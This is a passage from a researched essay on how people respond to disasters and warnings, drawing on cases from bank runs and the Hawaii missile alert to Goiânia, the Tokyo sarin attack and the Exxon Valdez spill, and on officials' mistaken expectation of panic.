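Officials can do more by changing what people have reason to expect. In the example with 100 depositors, the bank could announce that it will pay only the first 20 and then close until the loans mature. Everyone else is then sure of £1.03, however many people try to withdraw, so those who can wait have no reason to run. But Diamond notes that the number who really need cash varies. If 30 do, ten of them cannot get it.

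With deposit insurance, the government avoids that problem by promising to pay depositors no matter how many withdraw. It can make the promise credible because it can raise taxes, and the promise may cost little if people believe it. The insurance can also make bankers careless if regulators are lax.

In March 2023, such a promise covered depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank in New York, which failed two days after it. The Federal Reserve also began lending to other banks for up to a year, and by 19 April they had borrowed about $74 billion, according to the GAO (2023), the audit office of the US Congress. But nobody had formally promised to protect their uninsured depositors. Customers of First Republic Bank withdrew about $100 billion, and it failed on 1 May.

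Shops can't offer an equivalent of deposit insurance, but they can show customers that deliveries are arriving. O'Connell and colleagues suggest scheduling supermarkets' reserved hours for elderly and vulnerable customers after new stock arrives. A comment published by the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) also recommends telling people what is being done to keep essentials available. Neither measure relies on the belief that shoppers are greedy, and the purchase records suggest that few were.

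For an evacuation, the equivalent is to explain the boundary. Thornburgh told residents who should leave. His statement would have been more useful to a family six miles away if he had also explained why young children and pregnant women were at greater risk, why the line was at five miles, and what would make him move it. That might not have kept 140,000 people at home, because many no longer trusted the company or the state, but it would have given families a better basis for judging whether they needed to leave.

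Warnings about looting need care, because people who fear for their belongings may refuse to leave a house that is about to flood. The same warnings can draw police away from rescue work. Officials who have confirmed reports of looting can say where it happened and what the police are doing there, so that people elsewhere are not afraid to evacuate.

Reassurance also has to be true. If the bank's loans are losing value, depositors who believe a soothing statement and leave their money in will lose out to those who ignore it and withdraw. Officials who do not know whether a bank is sound, or whether a radiation reading is right, cannot honestly reassure people and would do better to tell them what they are checking and when they expect an answer.

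## How people respond to warnings and bad news

Mileti and Sorensen (1990), in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, reviewed more than 200 studies for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency and concluded that people do not panic in response to warnings, except in very rare circumstances. Those circumstances resemble the trapped crowd that Quarantelli and Dynes described more than a town that hears of a flood hours in advance. Much more often, the problem was delay, as most people who heard a warning did not act on it straight away. Yet many officials, even those who mean to be honest about a danger, expect people to flee when they hear of it.

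### From hearing a warning to acting on it

In Mileti and Sorensen's account, a person has to hear the warning, understand it, believe it, see that it applies to them and decide what to do. A warning can fail at any of these steps. Lindell and Perry (2012), in *The Protective Action Decision Model*, describe much the same sequence as questions that people ask themselves. They add that the process can start without an official warning, when somebody sees a funnel cloud or notices a neighbour packing a car.

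| Step | Question to settle | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hear | None yet | An English-language radio warning of a tornado in Saragosa, Texas, missed residents who listened to Spanish stations |
| Understand | What does this mean? | One person takes "flood" to mean a wall of water, and another expects it to reach their ankles |
| Believe | Is the threat real? | Everything outside looks normal |
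| Take it personally | Do I need to protect myself? | A family thinks the warning is for people nearer the river |
| Choose | What can I do, and what is best? | A notice to boil drinking water doesn't mention ice or brushing teeth |
| Act | Do I have to do it now? | The cat is missing, or a spouse has taken the car to work |

People check a warning at every step of responding to it, by ringing relatives, turning on the television and looking at what the neighbours are doing. Researchers call this milling, and Mileti and Sorensen found that it is usually the first response to a warning and often the second and third as well. It is the main reason telephone lines jam after an emergency announcement.

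Lindell and Perry explain that people who receive a warning look for more information whenever they can't answer one of their questions about it with a clear yes or no and think they still have time. A vague warning leaves more questions open, so people may keep checking until it is too late to leave. Those who believe they have time also use it to protect their property. Many people leave at the last minute before a hurricane and don't allow for how much wind and traffic will slow them down.

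Officials who wait until they are certain before warning people use up some of the time those people need to check the warning and escape. Suppose a dam is failing and the water will reach a village in 60 minutes. A family needs 15 minutes to pack and 20 to drive to high ground, which leaves 25 minutes to check the warning. If officials delay the warning by half an hour, the family has 30 minutes but needs 35, so the water will catch them even if they don't stop to check.

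Milling also has benefits. People who confirm a warning are more likely to do what it recommends, and calling a relative may get them a place to stay. But the outcome depends on what the others know. The students in Latané and Darley's smoke-filled room also looked to each other for confirmation, and seeing no one else react persuaded them to stay.

A better message can shorten the delay. Mileti and Sorensen say a warning should describe the hazard, the area at risk, the time people have, what to do and who is speaking. According to *The Legacy of Dennis S. Mileti*, some emergency managers call this list the "Mileti Model". Covering it often takes more than a sentence or two, and Mileti and Sorensen say warnings don't have to be short. Advertisers have to be brief because nobody wants to hear from them, but people who may be in danger are eager for information. If the message is short, they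 ask friends and neighbours for the rest, who may be wrong. People also rarely follow an instruction unless the message gives a reason that makes sense to them.

Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2017), in *Milling and Public Warnings*, tested mobile phone alerts of different lengths and found that longer messages made people less inclined to search for confirmation before acting. The participants were in no danger, and people warned of a real tsunami may read less carefully. Still, the result agrees with the field studies, in which people had less need to check warnings that were more specific and frequent.

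The model as a whole has weaker support than the advice on messages. Few people follow the steps in exact order. A teenager may evacuate only because it means a day off school, and a very credible source may get people to leave at once without any explanation. A model that allows for so many exceptions is hard to prove wrong. Mileti and Sorensen acknowledged that, to their knowledge, nobody had tested their whole model, and that most of the studies behind it relied on simple statistics. Even a good warning may not get everyone to leave. Harry Truman, who ran a lodge beside Mount St. Helens, believed that the volcano would erupt, but he refused to leave and died there in 1980.

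### The Martian broadcast of 1938

The familiar story of the *War of the Worlds* broadcast, in which listeners heard of an invasion and ran into the street, seems to contradict all this. Cantril's evidence for a large panic was three estimates: about six million people heard the broadcast, 28 percent of them took it for news, and 70 percent of those were frightened or disturbed. That comes to about 1.2 million people.

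In Slate (2013), the media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow dispute every step of this argument. Cantril relied on a poll taken six weeks after the broadcast, when newspapers had already widely reported the panic. He admitted that the poll's estimate of the audience was more than twice as large as any other, but defended it because the poll reached small communities and homes without telephones, which the ratings agencies missed. Pooley and Socolow also object that he counted people who were "frightened", "disturbed" or "excited" as having panicked, although radio thrillers regularly frightened people.

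Pooley and Socolow's best evidence comes from a ratings company, C. E. Hooper, which happened to telephone 5,000 households on the evening of the War of the Worlds broadcast. About 2 percent, or 100 households, were listening to the play, and nobody described it as a news broadcast. If Cantril's 28 percent had been right for this group, about 28 would have. Pooley and Socolow conclude that almost nobody was fooled.

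That goes further than a sample of 100 allows. With no cases among 100 households, the true share could have been as high as about 3 percent. Two percent of the 130 million Americans of the time is 2.6 million listeners, and 3 percent of those is nearly 80,000 people. The survey also missed homes without telephones, and people who were busy ringing the police could not have answered. The historian A. Brad Schwartz's view seems closer to the evidence. He told Michigan Public (2015) that the hysteria existed but was smaller than people think, and that the story of a nationwide panic was itself fake news.

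Far more people were frightened by the *War of the Worlds* broadcast than fled. Drawing on Schwartz and other recent research, Pooley and Socolow (2018) concluded in *When Historians Traffic in Fake News* that, on a generous reading, fewer than 50 people ran outside. The exact number is uncertain, since some people may have run outside and never told a reporter or researcher. But when Cantril's own colleagues asked six New York hospitals about patients admitted because of the broadcast, none had a record of any. They also checked a rumour that a Newark hospital had treated people for shock and found it inaccurate.

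The New York Times front page, which Snopes quotes, listed calls swamping the police among the signs of mass hysteria. In light of warning research, they look like milling, because someone who hears that Martians have landed in New Jersey and telephones the police is trying to find out whether it is true. The calls fit Mawson's report that most of the frightened believers contacted friends and relatives.

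### A missile alert in Hawaii

In a more recent false alarm, at 8.07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, an employee of the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent a real alert during a drill to phones, televisions and radios across the state. The phone message read: "Ballistic missile threat inbound to Hawaii. Seek immediate shelter. This is not a drill." The agency withdrew the alert through the same channels 38 minutes later.

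The phone message used 88 of the 90 characters the system then allowed. It named the hazard and the place, but not who had sent it or how long people had, and it did not explain what would count as shelter on islands where few houses have basements. Mileti and Sorensen's review would predict that people who received such a message would do a lot of checking. Sarah DeYoung of the University of Georgia and her colleagues later asked residents what they had done. According to UGA's *Don't panic*, most looked for more information about the attack instead of taking shelter immediately.

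Checking the alert was both sensible and dangerous. A missile from North Korea would have taken about 20 minutes to arrive, so anyone who spent 15 minutes on the phone would have had little time left. But the alert was false, and people could find that out by checking. The agency posted on social media at about 8.20 that there was no threat, 25 minutes before the correction reached people's phones.

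*Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019) compared tweets from the 38 minutes before Hawaii's false missile alert of January 2018 was retracted with tweets from the 38 minutes after. Before the retraction, people tried to make sense of the alert, shared it, asked whether it was real and expressed fear. Afterward, people began to condemn the mistake, say they had not known what to do and express distrust of the authorities. A separate Twitter study by Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver found that expressions of anxiety increased while the alert stood and took longer to subside among people who had shown little anxiety beforehand.

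Tweets are a poor sample of behaviour in an emergency because people who are running or carrying a child to shelter are not typing. Footage from the University of Hawaii shows students hurrying across campus, and another clip shows an adult lowering a child into a storm drain. The students were following the alert's instructions. The storm drain was a desperate choice of shelter, but the adult was trying to protect the child, unlike someone who abandons social ties to flee. The evidence is too thin to show how many people behaved worse, but it includes nothing like a crowd fighting over a shelter.

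### Does a false alarm weaken the next warning?

Officials hold back warnings partly because they fear panic, but they also worry that if a warning turns out to be wrong, people will ignore the next one. Mileti and Sorensen listed this second belief among the myths about warnings. They noted that about 70 percent of hurricane evacuation warnings at the time were false alarms, and that people on the coast tolerated them. But they expected warnings to lose their effect if false alarms were frequent, nobody explained them, and responding was a heavy burden.

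*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the share of recent warnings in the area that had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share (a typical difference between places) raised expected deaths by between 12 and 29 percent and expected injuries by between 14 and 32 percent. This is stronger evidence than a survey in one respect, because it does not depend on people predicting or remembering their own behaviour.

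The study has no data on what the victims did, and places with many false alarms may differ in ways that the statistics missed, such as how sturdy the houses are. A telephone survey by Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) provides some of the missing data. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. But in surveys of more than 4,000 residents of the south-eastern United States by JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019), a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people would protect themselves, and those who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to do so.

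Both surveys found that people's impressions of how often warnings were false bore little relation to the real rate. This may be because most households escape damage even when a warning is correct. Suppose a county has 20 tornado warnings in ten years, and tornadoes follow five of them, each damaging 1 percent of the houses in the warned area. A household that takes shelter every time does so 20 times, but has only about a 5 percent chance of being hit at any point in the ten years. Even if a tornado had followed every warning, each warning would have looked like a false alarm from 99 houses out of 100.

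If residents cannot tell a high false alarm rate from a low one, the rate probably doesn't change their behaviour directly. It might affect them indirectly, through local forecasters who sound less urgent or neighbours who have stopped responding to warnings. Nobody has shown this, so the link between false alarms and deaths remains plausible but unexplained.

An experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) suggests that including probabilities in warnings can reduce the harm from false alarms. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a system that sometimes warned of frost that never came. Many false alarms made people somewhat less likely to follow the advice, but moderate reductions in their number made little difference. Giving the probability of frost improved both compliance and decisions. Someone told there is a 30 percent chance of frost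 has no reason to think the forecast was wrong if none comes, unlike someone simply told to expect frost. The stakes were small, but the finding supports Mileti and Sorensen's claim that explaining a false alarm limits the damage.

Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and shorter notice did about equal harm, so the weather service could not save lives simply by warning more readily or more cautiously. Better forecasts would reduce both problems. When officials must decide with the forecast they have, Mileti and Sorensen advise them to warn if in doubt, because failing to warn of a disaster is worse than a false alarm. This seems right for a single rare event, but some counties receive several tornado warnings a year, and the casualty figures suggest that each unnecessary one may lead to more deaths and injuries in later tornadoes.

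### Being candid about doubts and drawbacks

Officials often fear that the public will trust them less if they give a probability, because doing so admits doubt. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read a fact such as an unemployment figure, presented either alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement that it might be somewhat higher or lower.

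People noticed the uncertainty, but it reduced their trust only slightly. Most of the loss came from saying in words that the figure could be higher or lower, while giving a numerical range caused little or none. This may be because a range shows readers how wrong the figure might be, whereas the verbal statement leaves them to imagine the worst.

These were everyday facts, and most readers had no decision to make about them. A mother who hears that the smoke from a chemical fire "may or may not" be toxic has to choose whether to leave. The source of the doubt also matters. In a review of experiments on scientific uncertainty, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice (2020) found that stating a margin of error usually did no harm, but reporting that experts disagreed often did. This fits Mileti and Sorensen's finding that conflicting warnings confuse people. Mileti and Sorensen recommend a panel of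 officials and scientists who give the same message together. Where the experts really do disagree, though, a panel that seemed united would mislead the public, and being honest about the disagreement can also do harm.

In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021), Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues had more than 13,000 people in the United States and Denmark read either vague statements about a vaccine or specific ones that disclosed good or bad features. People who learned of specific drawbacks were less willing to take the vaccine but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered trust and strengthened belief in conspiracy theories.

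An official who says that bad news will put people off is therefore right in this case. The experiment measured trust but could not measure how that trust would affect later decisions, so it cannot show whether candour does more good than harm in the long run. Suppose openness leads five people in every hundred to decline a vaccine this year. If the extra trust leads five more to take next year's vaccine or obey next year's evacuation order, the same number of people are gained as lost, though the number of lives saved may not equal the number lost.

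The vaccine result also applies to a particular kind of bad news, the drawbacks of a protective measure. Those drawbacks are reasons not to protect oneself, whereas news that a flood will be deep is a reason to leave. The experiment therefore doesn't support officials who play down a flood. The closest parallel in an evacuation would be admitting that the shelters are crowded or the roads slow, which might well keep some people at home.

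### What the crisis handbooks advise

Official guidance strongly favours openness. The World Health Organization's 2005 outbreak communication guidelines advise health authorities to announce an outbreak early, be transparent, find out what the public believes and plan their communication in advance. The WHO's 2017 guideline on emergency risk communication strongly recommends that officials say what they know and don't know at the time, and rates the evidence for this as moderate. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention trains officials in six principles: be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect.

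In *Fear of Fear* (2003), Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, and Jody Lanard argue that officials attempt the impossible when they try to get people to take precautions without frightening them. Officials assume that any fear is close to panic, though most people can bear a good deal of it. Sandman and Lanard use "panic panic" for officials' mistaken alarm that the public is about to panic. When people hoard antibiotics against official advice, for example, they are showing that they don't believe officials, and officials whose pride is hurt may call this panic.

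Sandman and Lanard advise leaders to treat fear as natural, admit their own fear, give people something to do and let them make some decisions themselves. The worst approach is to tell a frightened person that there is nothing to fear. Their example is Jeff Engel, a state epidemiologist in North Carolina, who told reporters in 2003 that fear of a deadly mosquito-borne disease was appropriate and should lead to precautions. The local Wal-Mart sold out of insect repellent, which Sandman and Lanard count as preparedness, though in another town the same shortage might have been reported as panic buying.

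The advice to give people something to do has the best support. Research on warnings supports it, and so does *Appealing to Fear* (2015), a meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues of 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction, and the effect was stronger when the message also told people what they could do about the danger. A typical person who saw a frightening message scored higher on these outcomes than about 61 percent of those who did not. Sandman and Lanard warn that trying to frighten people who are already very frightened can backfire. The meta-analysis found no conditions in which fear backfired, but most of the messages concerned matters such as smoking or illness, so it does not settle what happens to people who are already terrified.

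Other parts of the advice rest mainly on experience. Sandman and Lanard describe fear as a reservoir that people draw down in a crisis and then refill, but say this is only a metaphor. They present no test of whether people cope better when a leader admits to being afraid. There is more evidence against false reassurance, including the vaccine experiment and some real examples. Clarke describes how US Army representatives promised that chemicals from weapons they were destroying could not escape. After mustard gas and sarin did escape, they said the public had not been in danger. University of Arizona researchers found that many people did not trust the Army's promises, which would be a serious problem if the Army ever had to tell them to evacuate. This is a single case without a comparison, and people may have other reasons to distrust an army that handles nerve gas.

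Two of the CDC's principles, to be first and to be right, can conflict. Mileti and Sorensen recommend warning early, stating how likely the danger is and revising the message as the facts change. Agencies need a way to make those revisions. Hawaii's agency had a ready-made alert for an incoming missile but no ready-made message for withdrawing one, which helped a false alarm last 38 minutes even though staff recognised the mistake within minutes.

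## Slow, invisible and man-made disasters

A tornado or a bomb is over quickly, and afterwards everyone can see who was hit. Most of the evidence that people help each other comes from events of this kind. With radiation or polluted water, people cannot tell by looking whether they are in danger or who has already been harmed. The danger may last for months, and there is often a company or an agency to blame. Studies of these events describe far more suspicion and quarrelling, but contain little evidence of panic flight.

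### Radiation in Goiânia

In September 1987 two scavengers took apart a radiotherapy machine in an abandoned clinic in Goiânia, a Brazilian city of about a million people. They broke open a capsule of caesium-137, a highly radioactive material, and sold the remains to a junkyard owner, who noticed that the caesium glowed blue in the dark. Friends and relatives came to look. Some took home fragments the size of rice grains, and some rubbed the powder on their skin. People fell ill, but about two weeks passed before anyone recognised radiation sickness. By then the junkyard owner's wife had connected the illnesses with the capsule and taken what was left of it to the public health department. She and three other people died.

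When the news broke, the authorities checked people for contamination at a stadium. *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988), a review by the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, reports that they monitored about 112,000 people and found 249 contaminated, or one in 450. Petterson, who did fieldwork in the city that November and the following spring, puts the number monitored at 125,000 in *The Reality of Perception* (1988), and says that 128 of the 249 had contamination only on their clothing. He also says that officials tried to discourage people from coming. The IAEA reports that 74 percent of those monitored came of their own accord because they feared radiation.

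Petterson calls this "a virtual panic", but he describes people who took time off work and queued to see a technician with a Geiger counter. That is closer to milling, since people cannot detect caesium without an instrument. Residents also could not have guessed where the contamination had spread. Technicians monitored 159 houses, and 42 needed cleaning. About 50 vehicles were contaminated, and some bundles of contaminated waste paper had gone to other towns.

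Fear may also have made people ill. Among the first 60,000 people monitored, about 5,000 had symptoms such as rashes, vomiting and diarrhoea, but none of them was contaminated. Petterson attributes the symptoms to the perceived risk. But most of these people said they had fallen ill before the news broke and gave them a reason to be afraid. Fear may have distorted their memories, or many of them may have had ordinary illnesses. In a city of a million, thousands of people have an upset stomach or a rash in any fortnight, and after the announcement those people had the most reason to get checked.

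The worst behaviour came from people in no danger. Hotels in other cities turned away guests from Goiânia, pilots and bus drivers refused to carry them, and people in São Paulo stoned cars with Goiânia number plates. More than 8,000 residents asked for certificates declaring them free of contamination. The IAEA says sales of the state's main farm and textile products fell by a quarter. Petterson reports that the wholesale value of the state's farm output halved within two weeks, although the main crops grew outside the city and nobody ever showed that they were contaminated. He also says rival states exaggerated the danger to push prices down.

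Petterson reports larger losses than the IAEA does, and he had a professional interest in the subject. His consultancy, Impact Assessment, Inc., wrote a longer account, *Goiania Incident Case Study* (1988), which is among its papers for Nevada's nuclear waste office. Nevada was fighting a plan to bury the country's nuclear waste there, so evidence that fear alone could ruin a state's economy was useful to it. However, the firm paid for its own first visit to Goiânia, and both Petterson and the IAEA report that the losses were large.

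Radiation Studies Branch's *Psychological First Aid in Radiation Disasters*, a US training course, adds that doctors, relatives and neighbours refused to help victims, and that residents protested against burials in the local cemetery. The course suggests that a radiation disaster may lack the "heroic" and "honeymoon" phases, when people pull together early on. This overstates the case for Goiânia, where the junkyard owner's wife carried the source to the authorities and a local physicist arranged the evacuation of two areas on his own initiative.

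A pilot who refuses to fly with passengers from Goiânia has badly misjudged the consequences, but he is weighing them, so he has not panicked. The authorities had told people to avoid contaminated sites and anyone known to have been exposed, which was sound advice while victims still had caesium on their skin and clothes. The public extended it to everyone in the affected neighbourhoods, then to the city, and finally to the whole state and its cotton.

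The stigma outlasted the contamination. In *Silêncios Da Dor*, the anthropologist Telma Camargo da Silva (2017) drew on interviews from 2004 with young people who had lived through the accident as children, and found that they were still hiding it. Silva also describes many people who went to court to prove that the disaster had made them ill. The number of victims therefore remains in dispute, although the official count of contaminated people is 249.

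### Nerve gas in Tokyo

On the morning of 20 March 1995, members of the religious sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on trains in the Tokyo underground. *Deliberate chemical attack* (Byers, 2014) counts 12 deaths, 54 people severely injured, 980 moderately affected and more than 5,000 who sought medical care. Later sources put the deaths at 13 or 14. On these figures, about four in five of those who sought care had mild symptoms or none, but this does not show that most of them were merely frightened.

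But many of the mild cases were real. Most patients went home that day with headaches and "pinhole vision", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Luck Played Role in Aid for Victims*. Sarin shrinks the pupils, whereas fear widens them, so fear does not explain the pinhole vision. *The Sarin Disaster in Tokyo*, an observers' report, estimates that 5,000 to 6,000 people were exposed and says doctors found breakdown products of sarin in many patients. At St. Luke's International Hospital, near one of the affected stations, 110 medical staff were affected as well as 639 patients, according to *Gaps in Prehospital Care for Patients Exposed to a Chemical Attack*, a review of studies.

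Nobody tested every patient, so the number who had no exposure is unknown. It was probably some hundreds or more, since headaches and nausea have many causes. Still, Tokyo differs greatly from Goiânia, where officials found contamination in one person in 450. Goiânia strongly supports the claim that frightened people swamp hospitals after an invisible attack, but Tokyo supports it only weakly.

Patients in Tokyo also had little information. The fire department first told St. Luke's that there had been an explosion. At about 11 a.m., some three hours after the attack, the police announced on television that the poison was sarin. In one survey, 145 of 210 hospitals and clinics first learned this from the broadcast. Commuters with sore eyes had good reason to see a doctor, though the doctor might not have known what to look for.

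Researchers disagree about how much disasters harm mental health in the long run. In *Conventional Beliefs and Counterintuitive Realities*, Quarantelli describes two schools of thought on whether disasters cause severe psychological problems, and says they are hard to reconcile. Thirty years after the Tokyo sarin attack, about a quarter of the victims who answered a support group's survey probably had post-traumatic stress disorder, according to Japan Today's *Victims of 1995 Aum sarin attack struggling with PTSD, survey shows*. The share among all victims may be lower, because those who are still unwell are more likely to stay in touch with a support group. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, many evacuees suffered mental distress although, according to *Radiation Risk Perception, Breast Cancer Anxiety, and Mental Distress among Women*, the radiation doses were too low to raise cancer rates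 significantly.

### How an oil spill divided a town

After storms and floods, researchers have often found a "therapeutic" or "altruistic" community, in which neighbours forget old differences and work together. The sociologist William Freudenburg argued that disasters caused by people tend to produce the opposite, a "corrosive" community divided by blame and distrust. He emphasised "recreancy", the failure of institutions to do a job the public relies on them for. People who can't test their own water depend on a company to handle chemicals safely and on an agency to check. If both fail, residents lose trust in the organisations that would have to tell them when the water is safe again.

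The best-studied example began in March 1989, when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. Cordova, a town on the Sound, depended on fishing. In *Disaster, Litigation, and the Corrosive Community*, Picou, Marshall and Gill (2004) used data from three and a half years after the spill and found that being a party to a lawsuit and the stress of litigation were prominent sources of psychological stress and of the feeling that the community was damaged. They concluded that litigation prevents a town from recovering promptly.

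The fishermen who had lost the most also had the most reason to sue, so some of the stress linked to litigation may have come from lost income. But litigation probably also did some harm itself, if only by prolonging the dispute. In 1994 a jury ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages, and the case ended only in 2008, when the US Supreme Court cut the sum to about $500 million. For those 14 years, families did not know whether they would be compensated or ruined. The environmental damage also remained unresolved more than twenty years after the spill, when the official trustees classed only 10 of 26 species and other resources as recovered, according to Contexts' *The BP Disaster as an Exxon Valdez Rerun*.

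After an oil spill, the company's clean-up money can divide a town, as the oil can. Suppose one fisherman rents his boat to Exxon for the clean-up and earns more than in any other summer of his life, while his neighbour refuses to work for the company, or is never asked, and earns nothing. Each can accuse the other of making the disaster worse. A United Nations University account of the spill lists unequal hiring and fishermen's willingness or unwillingness to help among the sources of dispute in Cordova.

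The same account says that Cordova was full of conflict before 1989 and that the oil may only have given people a new reason to fight. It also says that researchers gathered more data on Cordova than on other towns, which may have made its quarrels look unusual. Ritchie's *Voices of Cordova* combines interviews and observation with earlier survey data to trace the spill's lasting social effects. Such work can show in detail how residents connect their quarrels with the oil, but not how many of those quarrels would have happened without the spill.

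### How solidarity fades

Solidarity also fades after floods and storms. In the 1990s the psychologists Krzysztof Kaniasty and Fran Norris, who had studied floods in Kentucky and later two hurricanes, proposed that a disaster first prompts a burst of help and then erodes the support people can count on. Suppose a woman could call on eight neighbours before a flood. Afterwards four have moved across town and two are busy repairing their own homes, so she can call on only two, though none of the eight has become less generous. In Kaniasty and Norris's model, this loss of support explains part of the distress that follows a disaster. People who receive plenty of help early on are more likely to keep believing that others will help them, which limits the distress.

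Ntontis, Drury and colleagues, in *Endurance or decline of emergent groups following a flood disaster*, looked for the reasons in York, an English city that flooded in December 2015. They interviewed 19 residents about 15 months later. Eleven said the sense of togetherness from the flood had lasted, and eight said it had not.

Those who still felt united mentioned having been through something terrible together, the problems they still shared, and an anniversary gathering with a bottle of champagne. One was moved and felt part of a collective when a charity paid £200 to each flooded household, months after he had stopped expecting help. Another said the feeling came back when the river rose again the following winter.

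Some of those who felt it had gone said that people band together in a crisis and go their own ways afterwards. One man said that being a flood victim could not be anyone's main identity for long, because people returned to their children and other concerns, some after three months and others after more than a year. A Gypsy Traveller said that during the flood her community had been seen simply as York residents, but that York "became separate again" once people went home.

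The sample is small and made up of volunteers. The researchers also asked about feelings of unity, and people can feel united without doing much for each other. But the explanations fit Kaniasty and Norris's account, since most are about changed circumstances and few are about people turning selfish.

The same decline happened on a much larger scale during the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 people in Britain set up thousands of mutual-aid groups, mostly through social media, to shop, collect prescriptions and telephone neighbours who could not go out. Many groups became quiet after the first lockdown eased, as volunteers returned to work and supermarkets offered more deliveries. From interviews with organisers, Maria Fernandes-Jesus and colleagues concluded that groups lasted longer if they adapted to new needs, formed alliances with other local organisations and looked after their own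 volunteers. Organisers whose groups collapsed early were probably harder to find, so the study is better evidence of how groups survive than of why most of them shrank.

These groups also show that an invisible danger doesn't always prevent solidarity. Some people did respond to the virus with suspicion, including abuse of people who looked East Asian, but volunteers could help without contact by leaving groceries on a doorstep. In Goiânia, many people believed that helping a victim meant touching something that could kill them.

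### The hazard or the authorities?

Some researchers object to a sharp line between natural and man-made disasters, and some of them argue that division comes mainly from how the authorities behave. The flood in York supports this view. The Environment Agency lifted a floodgate because water was about to enter its control room, and the river then flooded the surrounding area, including about 350 houses. The flood was partly the result of an official decision, yet it brought people together. Some bonded more strongly because they thought the authorities had left them to cope alone. Ntontis and colleagues also cite research in which aid imposed by officials disrupted solidarity after natural disasters by bringing back old inequalities.

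Goiânia is harder to explain this way. Technicians there accepted water and coffee in residents' homes, which people took as proof that the houses were clean. The government distributed 250,000 pamphlets and ran a 24-hour telephone line. The IAEA says that this raised confidence in official statements, though the agency relied mainly on information from experts the Brazilian government had chosen. Hotel managers in São Paulo had not seen technicians drinking coffee in these homes, and the refusals there came more from fear of radiation than from any mistake by officials in Goiânia.

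Officials may still have added to the fear. They set the limits for evacuating homes at about a tenth of the lowest international levels because of political pressure. Lorries carried 275 loads of waste out of the city. A family watching workers demolish a neighbour's house could reasonably have concluded that the whole street was deadly.

The hazard and official conduct together explain the division, because the same mistake by an agency can divide a town when the hazard is invisible but only annoy residents when it is visible. Residents can see what a tornado destroyed, so an official who denied the damage would convince nobody. After an oil spill, a company can dispute the damage to herring for years, and residents must decide which scientists to believe.

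### What decides which pattern appears

The cases differ in whether people could see the harm, how long it lasted, whom they blamed and what they could usefully do.

| Event | Visible harm? | Duration | Blame | Useful things to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London bombings, 2005 | Yes | Hours | The bombers | Treat wounds, share water | Strangers helped each other |
| York flood, 2015 | Yes | Months of repairs | Authorities, for poor support | Clean houses, fill sandbags | Unity that faded for some |
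| Goiânia, 1987 | No | Months | Clinic and regulators | Get checked | Stigma |
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | Oil yes, lasting damage often no | Years | Exxon | Paid clean-up work, lawsuits | Division |
| COVID-19, first wave in Britain | No | Months | Disputed | Shop for neighbours | Mutual aid that faded |

Five cases are too few to calculate how much each of the four features matters, but comparing them rules out some simple answers. Blame does not always divide people, since Londoners could all blame the bombers. It does more harm when the blamed party also pays wages or compensation to some residents but not others. Visibility matters because a flood marks the houses it has damaged, whereas an invisible contaminant can leave every resident under suspicion. Differences can grow over time, as some people are paid or move home while others wait.

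Having something to do helps most when anyone can join in. In York, about 250 residents and 25 groups volunteered to clean properties, fill sandbags and organise donations. In Cordova, much of the work came through Exxon, which chose whom to hire. Authorities usually can't make a hazard visible or shorten it, but they can offer screening to everyone who asks, share out the work and explain, before the first payments arrive, how they will decide on compensation.

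## Officials who expect panic and what they have withheld

People who cannot see a hazard depend on officials to tell them about it, and what officials say depends partly on how they expect the public to react. In the 1950 film *Panic in the Streets*, an official trying to contain a plague outbreak in New Orleans wants to keep the story out of the press. Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* (2021) argues that disaster films have repeated this plot ever since, with experts who work in secret because they think a panic would be worse than the danger. Real officials have sometimes withheld information too. Several later said they had been afraid of causing panic, though that may not always have been their real reason.

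### Who believes that people panic

In 1975 Dennis Wenger and three colleagues published *It's a Matter of Myths*, an early survey of what the American public believed about disasters. Most later studies also dealt with the public or with news coverage, so for decades researchers knew little about what the people who run disaster response believed. In *Local Offices of Emergency Preparedness (LEMA) Belief in Disaster Mythology* (1993), Fischer and Drain tested 54 local emergency directors in one Midwestern state on how people behave in disasters. The directors averaged 65 percent, which was still low but better than their predecessors had done some fifteen years earlier.

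Later surveys found similar beliefs in other countries. Alexander (2007), in *Misconception as a Barrier to Teaching about Disasters*, put 19 statements to students in Massachusetts and trainee emergency workers in Italy, and found strong belief in both countries that panic and looting are widespread after disasters. Nogami (2018), in *Disaster myths among disaster response professionals and the source of such misconceptions*, compared 401 Japanese disaster professionals with 600 lay people and found that both groups believed five common myths to some extent. The mass media were linked to belief in all five myths among lay people but only one among professionals, who probably pick up most of these beliefs elsewhere.

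In early 2024, Alkalai Tavori and Adini surveyed 516 Israeli first responders and 504 members of the public for *Unraveling myths*. Ninety percent of the responders and 84 percent of the public agreed that panic is common in disasters. Eighty-nine percent of responders and 78 percent of the public thought disasters call for massive law enforcement. About six in ten in each group agreed that giving people minimal information reduces panic. More than two-thirds of the responders had been at a disaster and nearly as many had recently been trained, but most still believed panic was common. The survey took place less than four months after the Hamas attack of October 2023, and responders recruited one another, so the sample may not represent Israeli emergency services in calmer times.

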